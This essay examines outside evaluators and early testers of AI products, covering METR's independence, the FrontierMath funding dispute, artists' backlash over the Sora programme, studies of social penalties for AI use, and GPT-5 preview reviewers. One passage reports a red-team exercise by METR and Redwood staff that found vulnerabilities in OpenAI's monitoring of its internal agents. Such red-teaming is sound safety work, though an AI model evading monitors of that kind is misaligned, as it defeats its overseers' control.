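Cards also credit whole organisations. METR contributed to the cards for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, according to Wikipedia's *METR* article. Crediting an organisation draws less attention to individual staff, and the organisation can publish its own account, as METR did for GPT-5. But a well-known name makes an incomplete test seem thorough. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it but could not verify how effective the final configuration was. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Someone who heard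 only that the institute had tested GPT-5.5 would probably have assumed there was independent evidence of its safety.

### METR says it is not an auditor

METR had this problem with GPT-4. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to test early versions of the model for abilities such as seeking power. The GPT-4 system card acknowledged that ARC could not fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. The card said that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

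Despite these caveats, people thought that METR was auditing the AI companies. Some believed that it had an official oversight role at all the leading ones and would warn the public if it saw anything alarming. More than a year after GPT-4's release, METR corrected them in a post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. The post said that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and that its work on them had been informal pilots or research collaborations. Because of its NDAs, METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies had not formally committed to considering its findings when deciding on a release.

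METR gave up some prestige by saying this, but the misunderstanding was dangerous for it. If GPT-4 had caused a disaster, people would have asked why METR, its supposed auditor, had kept quiet. METR was in a much better position to answer having already said that it wasn't the auditor. The belief that METR was already watching the companies could also have discouraged others from starting similar organisations, or governments from doing the job themselves. METR said in the post that it would be happy to see others enter the field, and that its own priority was to develop methods any auditor could use.

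METR now publishes much more under its own name, so readers depend less on a company's summary. In the two and a half weeks to November 5, 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, the main acceleration study and a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Each describes a specific piece of work, so it is harder to mistake for general approval of the company.

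### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

Outside experts can also help a company without knowing it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0 percent. Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project shortly before that announcement.

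The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, according to a LessWrong post that The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* drew on in January 2025. They had signed NDAs, but only to keep the problems secret. Most believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it.

That month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so rival companies didn't have the same access.

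Epoch stayed silent partly because its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November, but received it only in time for the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch at first stressed this restriction, while admitting that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch then acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, many of whom didn't know this. When Epoch disclosed the partnership in December, it still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

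Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor replied that this was not very reassuring, because nobody could check whether OpenAI kept its word. People also worried about uses the agreement didn't cover, since a company that can run a hard test on each experimental version of a model learns which changes improve it, even if it never trains on the questions. Some people thought that contributors had taken part to help the world notice dangerous progress in AI, and would not have wanted to speed it up.

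The affair damaged reputations even though nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had cheated. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, and Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. By January 21, Fortune had covered the story in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). One LessWrong commenter didn't mind Epoch taking OpenAI's money but objected to its hiding the arrangement, and predicted that people would not trust Epoch in future.

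The mathematicians were in a worse position than a red teamer who signs a restrictive NDA, because a red teamer at least knows which company the work is for and can refuse. The mathematicians could not weigh the credit against the drawbacks of helping OpenAI. By the time they learned the facts, OpenAI owned the problems.

Epoch apologised and began contacting contributors individually. It said that all future contributors would be able to find out about industry funding and data access before taking part, and that it would also tell the public. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for the 50 reserved problems, so Epoch could run a test whose answers no AI developer had seen. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of problems.

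Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The largest recent entry is $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that also features in the dispute over whether METR is independent.

### The charge that evaluators are too close

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which METR had assessed, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "such as METR" access close to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. METR had devoted a 2024 post to explaining that it did not oversee anyone. Days after Amodei's proposal, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges thought the comparison so misleading that METR was complicit in a lie if it did not correct the comparison.

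Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives also considered the existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies. These evaluators could lose work if officials who distrust them turn to ordinary auditing and consulting businesses instead.

Gyges's most serious objection was about friendships between METR's staff and people at AI companies. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thought the same rules would probably bar METR from assessing Anthropic.

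Curi gave an example from METR's work on OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer for that investigation, but the marriage would matter for any future work on OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

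Someone who has trained a frontier model is more likely to notice what a company has left out. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an appeal for donations that METR needs to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies. But a former employee may have friends at the company, and a current evaluator may want a job there. METR disclosed that one of the people who worked on its November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman points out that METR could still truthfully answer "No" on the standard checklist, which asks only whether evaluation staff work for the company at the same time.

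METR has set itself a stricter test than the checklist. Under its policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many reasonable outsiders would trust an assessment of Anthropic less if someone who worked on it was discussing a job there. METR deserves credit for revealing the talks, since critics would otherwise probably not have known about them, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. The general statement about social ties is even less useful, because readers can't learn from it whether the person judging a particular report is a friend of the person who wrote it.

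### Money, staff and the power to say no

METR's reply on money is more convincing. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier-company employees or at their direction. The second rule was looser when Barnes wrote her appeal. METR was then open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. She listed this among the conflicting incentives from which METR was "definitely not immune".

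Other evaluators have less strict rules on cash than METR. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce says it accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes established industries as its model and favours fair payment for evaluators. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

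It does not cover everything of value, however. AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models, and Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and it has to run the models it evaluates. But the companies also supply tokens for METR's general research and engineering. If they stopped, METR would have to find the money or do less research, so it depends on them to some extent. METR is open about this, which lets readers take it into account.

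Gyges also traced money through several intermediaries. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded ARC before METR separated from it. More recently METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone knew in advance where the RAND money would end up, but concedes there is no proof.

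METR's funding rules don't cover a route like this, because a foundation is neither an AI company nor one of its employees. The link is also much weaker than a direct payment. An investor in Anthropic might want a lenient evaluator to protect the investment, or a tough one because they fear the technology. Bak-Coleman argues that motives matter less than how the arrangement looks from outside, and asks how people would feel about an evaluator of oil companies funded by a charity backed by oil investors. Most would want to know about the connection, and many would doubt the results. That doubt harms an evaluator that needs the public's trust, whether or not the money affects its work.

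Some assessors have ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Bak-Coleman notes that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. Such a tie could make the assessor too harsh on OpenAI, or lead people to dismiss fair criticism as a rival's.

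Gyges says that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. A group that size can't supervise everything a frontier company does, and METR's rules about money and conflicts of interest don't address that limit. But it can find specific faults. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. The staffing objection is a good reason to reject the comparison with bank supervision, but not to ignore what METR finds.

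Gyges's last objection was that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't send its regulator away, but METR's staff know they could lose access if they "don't play nice". Gyges ranked this as the least of the objections, but it may be the hardest for METR to answer, because no disclosure or funding rule can give it a legal right to access. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence in the sense of holding no equity in the company, but an evaluator with no equity still needs Anthropic's permission for access.

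METR's best reply to doubts about its independence is its record. After METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, Anthropic kept working with METR and prepared changes to the report. METR then wrote an updated review that took those changes into account. It published both versions of its review, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see what it said before Anthropic responded. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated one unwelcome finding, but weaker evidence that it would tolerate a finding that delayed a major release, because it would then have far more to lose by continuing to work with METR.

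## Backlash against artists who test creative tools

Critics of METR doubt that it keeps enough distance from the companies it examines, but most still want somebody to examine those companies. Artists who test a video or image generator, by contrast, often work among people who wish the tool didn't exist. Their colleagues may believe that the company trained it on artists' work without asking, and that it will take artists' jobs. Colleagues who believe this hardly care about the terms of the test, because they see joining at all as taking the company's side.

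Early-access artists also risk backlash because they succeed by making something good with the tool. The company can show the result to the public, and other artists can read it as a sign that clients will soon need fewer of them. Red teamers succeed when the model fails, so a finding like Andrew White's nerve agent doesn't look like an advert for GPT-4.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists. Most were strongly opposed to using generative AI, for text as well as images, and they overwhelmingly reported that it had made their working lives worse, with more stress and fewer jobs. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that 99 percent of visual artists in a 2026 study, probably the same survey, disliked AI and 85 percent refused to use it at all. People who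 hate AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true shares could be lower. Unless they are much lower, a typical illustrator who joined an AI company's testing programme would annoy most of their colleagues.

Some artists have lost work after being accused of using AI. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) is an interview study of online communities that sell drawings on commission. Members hold public contests, called *AI duidu*, to settle whether an artist secretly used AI. Interviewees said that artists who lost these contests were blacklisted, became the subject of public warnings and lost commissions, and that some lost their certification on the platform after mass reporting. But a banned artist could open a new account, and one whose customers were outside the community could keep denying the charge.

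Those artists were accused of deceiving paying customers, which an open tester hasn't done. Still, onlookers often took an artist's withdrawal from a contest as a confession. If a suspicious client asks whether an artist has been using an unreleased AI tool, an NDA may require the artist to refuse to answer, and the client could take the refusal the same way.

Artists who test AI tools might be judged less harshly if they are open about it. In the interviews for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who reject generative AI, several participants wanted people who use it to say so. They also often distinguished between using it to make money and using it privately. By those standards, an artist who tests a tool openly and without pay is the easiest to defend. Paying testers would address the complaint that companies exploit them, but it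 might make their peers angrier.

### The Sora protest

The best-known revolt by early-access artists came from people who liked working with AI. In February 2024, OpenAI unveiled Sora, which turns written descriptions into short videos. It kept Sora from the public for most of the year while invited artists tried it. In July it published several videos by artists, as Shibu recounts in *Testers Leak OpenAI's New AI Video Generator*.

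In October OpenAI invited Jake Elwes, who had worked with AI for nearly a decade and had made a deepfake drag cabaret with the performers' consent. In a personal account, Elwes recalls telling OpenAI early on that any contribution would have to engage critically with the system. One idea was to feed OpenAI's terms of use into Sora as prompts. But as the programme moved quickly on Slack, Elwes and some of the others grew uncomfortable with unpaid work that OpenAI seemed to present as an honour.

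On November 26, 2024, the group put a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos through the testers' access. In an open letter posted with it, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their Sora films screened, but the group thought the reward tiny compared with the publicity OpenAI would get. The group also objected to needing OpenAI's approval for each video.

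The protesters accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning that it was using artists' reputations "to tell the world that Sora is a useful tool for artists". They did not object to AI in art, and pointed out that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they did. They recommended video generators that anyone can download and run, and asked for fair pay.

Visitors made 217 videos in the roughly three hours before OpenAI cut off access, according to Elwes (2024) in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, a website the protesters set up afterwards. Most headlines called it a leak, a word Elwes rejects because the group had only connected a public web page to OpenAI's servers. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, likewise noted that losing the model itself would have hurt OpenAI far more. People with the model could have kept running Sora on their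 own machines.

OpenAI paused Sora for all its testers, including those who took no part in the protest. A spokesperson told Goldman that hundreds of artists had helped set priorities for new features and safeguards, and that they had volunteered and were not obliged to give feedback or use the tool. OpenAI promised to keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programmes.

That reply is fair, since nobody had to join, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI controlled what the artists could show. Artnet News reported that testers had no obligations beyond keeping details of Sora's development confidential. One tester wrote that he could publish whatever he made so long as he respected intellectual property rights. The protesters had said that OpenAI had to approve their work before they could share it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI checked each video but rarely refused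 one. Even then, the check would matter to an artist who wanted to make a film mocking OpenAI.

### How many protested, and who disagreed

News reports gave different numbers for the protesters. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to 'AI Overlords' and Leak OpenAI's Sora Video Generator* said 16 people wrote the letter, as did Shibu, while Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* (2024) put the group at around 20. The copy of the letter on the protesters' website has 17 credits, one of which covers two people, and then mentions "other anonymous Sora testers". The reporters were probably counting from the same list, and only some of them allowed for the anonymous members.

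It is harder to tell how many of them were testers. Elwes writes that artists and "hacktivists" composed the letter together, and Data Phoenix said only that the group included at least two members of the early-access programme. Quartz reported that more than 630 people had signed a public version by the next morning. But anyone could sign it, and the programme had fewer members than that.

The usual figure of about 300 artists in the programme seems to come from the protesters, who wrote that OpenAI had offered access to roughly that many. OpenAI said only "hundreds". Some of the 300 may never have used Sora. If 20 of them protested, that is about 7 percent of those offered access.

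Some of the other 93 percent may also have been unhappy. But André Allen Anjos, a musician known as RAC who had access and didn't join the protest, said that most of the artists were excited to be involved. He also said that his NDA limited what he could say, Tech.co reported. The public heard much more from the protesters because they had already broken with OpenAI and could speak at length, while satisfied testers had to be careful about what they said.

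The fullest defence of the programme came from the tester who said he could publish freely. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), he called OpenAI's terms "more than fair" because he got free use of a remarkable tool and a head start on other professionals, and didn't have to report bugs or promote the company. He had entered the competition and agreed that the prizes, around $1,500, were low. (A GPT-4 red teamer on $100 an hour would have earned that in 15 hours.) But he wasn't famous, and OpenAI had paid for him to travel and show his work beside talented artists. He considered his link with a leading AI company excellent publicity.

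His account supports the protesters' claim that the programme was a publicity exercise, since it offered exhibitions, travel and a film competition, but he thought he was getting a good deal. It also shows that a connection with an AI company can help an artist whose audience likes AI art, though the same connection could ruin a children's book illustrator. He resented the letter's portrayal of the testers as naïve pawns of a multinational. The protesters had called everyone in the programme "PR puppets", including people who had never complained.

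He also objected on practical grounds that free video models need expensive hardware and technical skill, and said he could not afford to follow the protesters' advice. Elwes concedes much of this and acknowledges that being able to cut ties with a big technology company is a privilege. Boucher, an artist and blogger, wondered why anyone had signed up, since publicity is an obvious purpose of early access. He still wanted companies to pay artists and listen to them.

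The protesters also gave up their access to Sora and, by their own account, to any future OpenAI programme. Elwes mentions a backlash from other artists. When Artnet News asked whether they feared repercussions, the group declined to answer. Tech.co raised the possibility of a legal dispute over the NDA, but Elwes mentions no legal threat in the account published in December.

By December 12, OpenAI had released Sora to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, so the protest delayed it only briefly, if at all. The Sora 2 app followed in September 2025 and caused a much larger dispute, this time over the use of real people's faces. According to Fortune (2025), Creative Artists Agency, which represents Scarlett Johansson, and United Talent Agency, which represents Greta Gerwig, opted their clients out, and United Talent Agency called the app "exploitation, not innovation". Other celebrities let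 OpenAI use their likenesses. An actor at either agency who wanted to work with OpenAI on Sora would now be publicly at odds with their own agent.

### Film-makers and musicians who joined later

Since the protest, the artists who have drawn the most anger over AI have had closer ties to AI companies than any tester had. Natasha Lyonne, star of the series *Poker Face*, announced in 2025 that she would direct *Uncanny Valley*, a science-fiction comedy made partly with AI. She co-founded the film's studio, Asteria, which says it uses a "clean" model trained only on work it has licensed or cleared.

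The A.V. Club's *Natasha Lyonne addresses backlash to her AI "hybrid" movie* describes how some of her fans turned against her anyway. The Daily Dot quoted one Reddit user who had "lost a ton of respect for her" and another who would have preferred to learn that she was a Scientologist. Lyonne said that people had misread the headlines and turned her into "some weird Darth Vader character".

Training a tool on licensed data addresses the complaint about stolen work, but not the worry about jobs. Salon (2025) argued that even if Lyonne involved technical artists, her example would embolden other studios to use AI without doing the same. An artist who tests a tool carefully can't do much about that objection, because it concerns what other people will do with the tool later.

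In December 2025, Fortune (2025) still described Lyonne as a co-founder of Asteria and the director of *Uncanny Valley*, so the documented harm was insults and lost goodwill. However, she partly owns the studio, so others couldn't easily take the film away from her, and the public wouldn't know if other producers had decided not to offer her parts.

The hip-hop producer Timbaland became a strategic adviser to the AI music generator Suno in October 2024. In June 2025 he launched an AI company and an AI singer called TaTa. Hundreds of people objected online. According to AllHipHop's *Timbaland Changes His Tune As Backlash Over AI Artist Intensifies*, he first replied with an AI-made video, essentially telling them to get over it, then posted a more sincere message saying that he still worked with human artists and didn't train AI on their music.

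Later that month a producer called K Fresh threatened legal action unless Timbaland apologised within 24 hours for using K Fresh's beat in a Suno remix without permission. AllHipHop's *Timbaland Apologies To Producer, Averting All-Out AI War* reports that Timbaland apologised and admitted he hadn't checked where the beat came from. This was the most concrete consequence he faced, but using someone else's work would have caused trouble even without AI. That November, after a year of backlash, he still had his role at Suno and was publicly supporting its deal with the record company Warner. Black Enterprise quoted a fan who accused him of destroying his legacy "for a couple of $$".

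A24, a film studio known for artistic horror films and thrillers, faced the same backlash in June 2026 after it took $75 million from Google and agreed to develop film-making tools with Google DeepMind. *A24 Films succumbs to the AI darkside* (Bellamy, 2026) quotes the terms of the deal, under which A24 gets access to DeepMind's research and infrastructure, DeepMind's researchers help the studio build new ways of working, and Google gets no access to A24's films or data.

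Loyal fans responded with "waves of criticism" (mxdwn Movies, 2026, *A24 Gives Explanation For Research Partnership With Google's AI Unit*). A24 said the tools would be nothing like the prompt-driven generators that make people uncomfortable (Howard, 2026, *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well*). A spokesperson added, "We'd rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines" (Gonzalez, 2026, *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash*). Many artists who test AI tools could give the same reason. That reason didn't calm A24's critics, although coverage from the first week can't show whether anybody stopped buying tickets.

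Artists who work with AI can also attract hostility when they have no link to an AI developer. When Christie's held its first auction of AI art in early 2025, artists objected that AI models relied on data taken without regard to copyright, as van Heerden (2025) describes in *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art*. A company's invitation may therefore add less to the hostility than the decision to work with AI at all.

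Lyonne, Timbaland and A24 had money or a formal role at stake, and they promoted what they were doing. Someone who tries a tool for a month has committed far less and would probably attract less anger, but also has less protection. A famous producer can survive hundreds of rude comments, while a freelance illustrator might lose two regular clients after appearing in a company's showcase, and no newspaper would report it. The lack of documented job losses among famous people is therefore weak evidence about everyone else.

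### Experiments on people who use AI

Experiments can detect penalties too small to make the news. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports the best-known set, which tested whether people think less of workers who use AI. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, and had more than 4,400 online participants. Dolan (2025) describes the designs in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

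In the first experiment, 497 participants each imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard at work. Those who imagined the AI tool expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to admit using it.

In the second experiment, 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

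In the third experiment, 1,718 participants acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. They knew that their own pay would depend on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often tended to prefer daily users.

In the last experiment, 1,006 participants judged candidates for manual work, such as writing notes by hand, or for digital work, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who didn't use AI again saw AI users as lazier and a worse fit, especially for the manual work. When the job clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared and AI users had a slight advantage.

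Reif, Larrick and Soll's poster on the first three experiments, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), charts the effects without giving figures. An experiment on software engineers gives a better idea of their possible size. In Acar, Gai and colleagues' *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. When reviewers believed the author had used AI, they rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues had found no such differences.

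The penalty may depend on how common AI is in the profession. Only 41 percent of the engineers in that experiment had adopted AI, and among reviewers who had, the penalty was 0.02 standard deviations, or practically nothing. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) tested professional programmers, 97.8 percent of whom used AI to generate code. It found no penalty for disclosing AI help, and its estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier study. Most technical testers work among people like these programmers. If Jiang and colleagues are right about visual artists, the peers of an illustrator who tests image generators are much more like the managers who had never used AI.

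The type of task also matters. In 2025 experiments summarised in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people judge someone more harshly for using AI on tasks that bind people together than for using it to write code or organise a schedule, because they take it as a sign that the person cares less. The summary doesn't mention art, but many people value a painting partly because somebody cared enough to make it, so artists may well face the harsher judgement.

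Experiments with art have mostly tested reactions to the work rather than to the artist. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes one in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less likeable, beautiful, novel and meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 11,123 people judged 50 pictures and tended to attribute the ones they liked to humans, whatever the real source. An audience might therefore like an artist's Sora film until the credits reveal that the artist used Sora. Neither result shows whether viewers would then avoid the artist's other work, and the second study includes no data on purchases.

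None of these experiments included someone who had tested a tool without adopting it. An artist can spend forty hours with a video generator, tell the company that it is bad and go back to drawing by hand. The penalty in Reif and colleagues' experiments came largely from a belief that AI users are lazy, which would make little sense for someone who took on extra work to examine a tool. But the experiments didn't cover consent or lost jobs, the grievances that artists raise most often, so they could understate other artists' anger at testers. A useful study would compare how artists judge a colleague who tested a tool and praised it, one who tested it and criticised it, and one who turned the company down.

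The evaluators in Reif and colleagues' experiments also knew the employees only from a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker when people know each other. Colleagues might give the benefit of the doubt to a tester with a long record of defending artists' rights, or they might feel all the more betrayed.

*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) explains that freelancers often deal with such judgements by hiding their use of AI, because their next job depends on clients' ratings. An artist can't hide it once a company has put their name on a showcase film. Waiting for attitudes to change may be more realistic. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters from 2021 and found that early resistance gave way to practical use between 2022 and 2024, before some second thoughts in 2025. But its year-by-year ratings come from only nine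 people, and the strong opposition that Jiang and colleagues found dates from 2026. Some colleagues will probably still hold it against an artist who accepts an invitation now.

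## Backlash against people who review models before release

Preview reviewers have a friendlier audience than artists do. Most of their readers and viewers already use AI and want to know whether the next model is good, so few object when a reviewer accepts an AI company's invitation. But they do object if the reviewer recommends a model that then disappoints them, and some decide that the company must have paid for the praise.

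The way companies arrange previews encourages that suspicion. A company chooses a few people with large followings and has them sign an NDA. These reviewers try the model for a few hours to a few weeks, while the company is still changing it. Their verdicts appear at launch, when hardly anyone else has used the model. Over the next few days, other people try it, often in a different app or with different settings, and find out whether the reviewers were right.

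### The GPT-5 preview

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. That day Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about AI models, disclosed that OpenAI had invited him, Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang to its headquarters a couple of weeks earlier. Willison had to sign an NDA and a video release waiver, and could only guess which model the event was about. The five developers spent a couple of hours of paid time experimenting with GPT-5 while a professional crew filmed them. The video went up on YouTube for the launch.

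The five reviewers brought their favourite quick tests to the filming. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and Browne used a ball and a hexagon. These tests work well on camera but tell a programmer little about what a week of work with the model would be like. In *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, another of the five recalled thinking straight after the filming that they would need better tests.

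All five also had early access to the models. In *GPT-5*, Willison (2025) called the model his new favourite after two weeks of daily use, but added that it was "not a dramatic departure" from earlier ones.

The blog post *Don't learn the wrong lesson* describes the backlash against Browne, who runs a programming channel on YouTube. Browne loved GPT-5, but many other people hated it and called him a shill, someone who praises a product because of a hidden interest in it. He then made a second video, which the blogger considered basically an apology, except that Browne didn't accept that he had been wrong at the time. He said the GPT-5 now available was not the one he had tested. He also seemed to have decided that being sincere wasn't worth the abuse.

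Willison also attracted suspicion, despite his disclosure and milder praise. In *GPT5 is worse than 4.1-mini for text*, the Hacker News user hitradostava (2025) cited him and the chief executive of Cursor, a coding tool, as evidence that OpenAI had its "PR machine working amazingly". But the thread was small, and the blogger's account is the main record of the accusations against Browne. These sources show that early reviewers were insulted, but they don't show that either man lost income or followers.

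### Whether the public got the same model

Browne's explanation is plausible. The preview models changed several times during the two weeks, which made it harder for Willison to judge the version that OpenAI launched. Many people also used GPT-5 differently, through ChatGPT, where software called a router sent each question to either a fast, weak model or a slower, stronger one. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a collection of early reactions, Mowshowitz reported that the router was broken at first and still worked poorly after that. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access, found that the router treated a question as easy about two-thirds of the time. Paying subscribers could choose the stronger model themselves, if they knew to do so.

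Hylak warned that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was not the same as GPT-5 in the API, and that at the lowest reasoning setting it behaved like "a completely different model". He still thought it was fantastic with the right software around it, but he called ChatGPT "really bad right now" and said he had no idea how OpenAI had let that happen. A reviewer who praised GPT-5 in a coding tool and a ChatGPT user who called it stupid could therefore both be right.

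Some of the anger had little to do with what the reviewers had tested, and a developer trying out GPT-5's coding could hardly have predicted it. OpenAI withdrew older models when it launched GPT-5, and Fortune (2025) described users mourning favourite models they had used as therapists, friends and romantic partners.

But changes and a broken router don't explain every complaint. Hitradostava used GPT-5 through Cursor and the API, without ChatGPT's router, and found it slow, unreliable and worse than an older, smaller model on every one of their own tests for a text-summarising product. Browne's fellow participant argued that most early critics had never used GPT-5 for real work and were reacting to headlines and misleading charts, and that opinion improved later, as it had with OpenAI's earlier o1 model. That may be true of most critics, but not of hitradostava. After a few days, Mowshowitz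 thought GPT-5 was a good set of models but not a great one. If so, an ecstatic review on launch day would have been too strong even without the router.

The blogger thought that taking part in the launch had influenced Browne, although Browne denied it. In the blogger's view, a reviewer who already likes a model will like it more after visiting the company and appearing in its marketing. The blogger had noticed the same thing at technology conferences, where recording a podcast was more exciting than at home. This is only an anecdote, but an honest reviewer might not notice such a bias.

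### Reviewers who qualified their praise

Other people with early access gave narrower or more mixed verdicts. In Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, Hylak introduced himself as an "early-access partner of OpenAI". He called GPT-5 the closest thing yet to artificial general intelligence and exceptional at software engineering, but said it wrote worse than GPT-4.5 and perhaps GPT-4o.

The economist Tyler Cowen said he had early access to GPT-5 and praised its answers to his questions about economics, history and ideas. Mowshowitz liked that Cowen made no claim about other people's needs, but pointed out that he had also strongly praised o1 and o3. Cowen may just have liked all three models, but a company that invites people who liked its last two models will probably get good reviews of the next one without paying or asking for them.

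Willison discloses more than most reviewers about what he receives, and keeps a public record of benefits connected to his writing, including travel, event tickets and equipment. When Microsoft showed him a coding tool before release, he wrote that it had covered his flight, hotel and some dinners but hadn't paid him for his time. When the chip maker NVIDIA sent him a computer to try, he told readers they could call the result a sponsored post, and added that NVIDIA had set an embargo date but had no say in what he wrote. Readers who know about the free computer may still think it affected his judgement.

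### What American law requires

Reviewers in the United States may also have a legal duty to disclose their ties to the seller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, explains this duty in its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023. The guides apply to people who recommend a product and have a material connection to the seller, meaning a tie that could affect how much weight the audience gives the recommendation.

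Payment is the obvious example, but free products and family or business relationships can also count, whether or not the company asks for a good review in return. The guides also mention early access to a product and the chance to appear in promotional media. Paid time at OpenAI's headquarters would therefore very likely qualify, and unpaid early access could too, though a trivial benefit might not.

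An endorser must disclose a material connection if a significant minority of the audience wouldn't understand or expect it. Viewers generally expect a company to pay the celebrities in its adverts, for example, but not a person who recommends the same product on their own channel. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. It must tell people enough about the connection to judge how much it matters, but it doesn't have to state the fee. A reviewer who said only "I had early access" would mislead people if the company had also paid for the reviewer's time.

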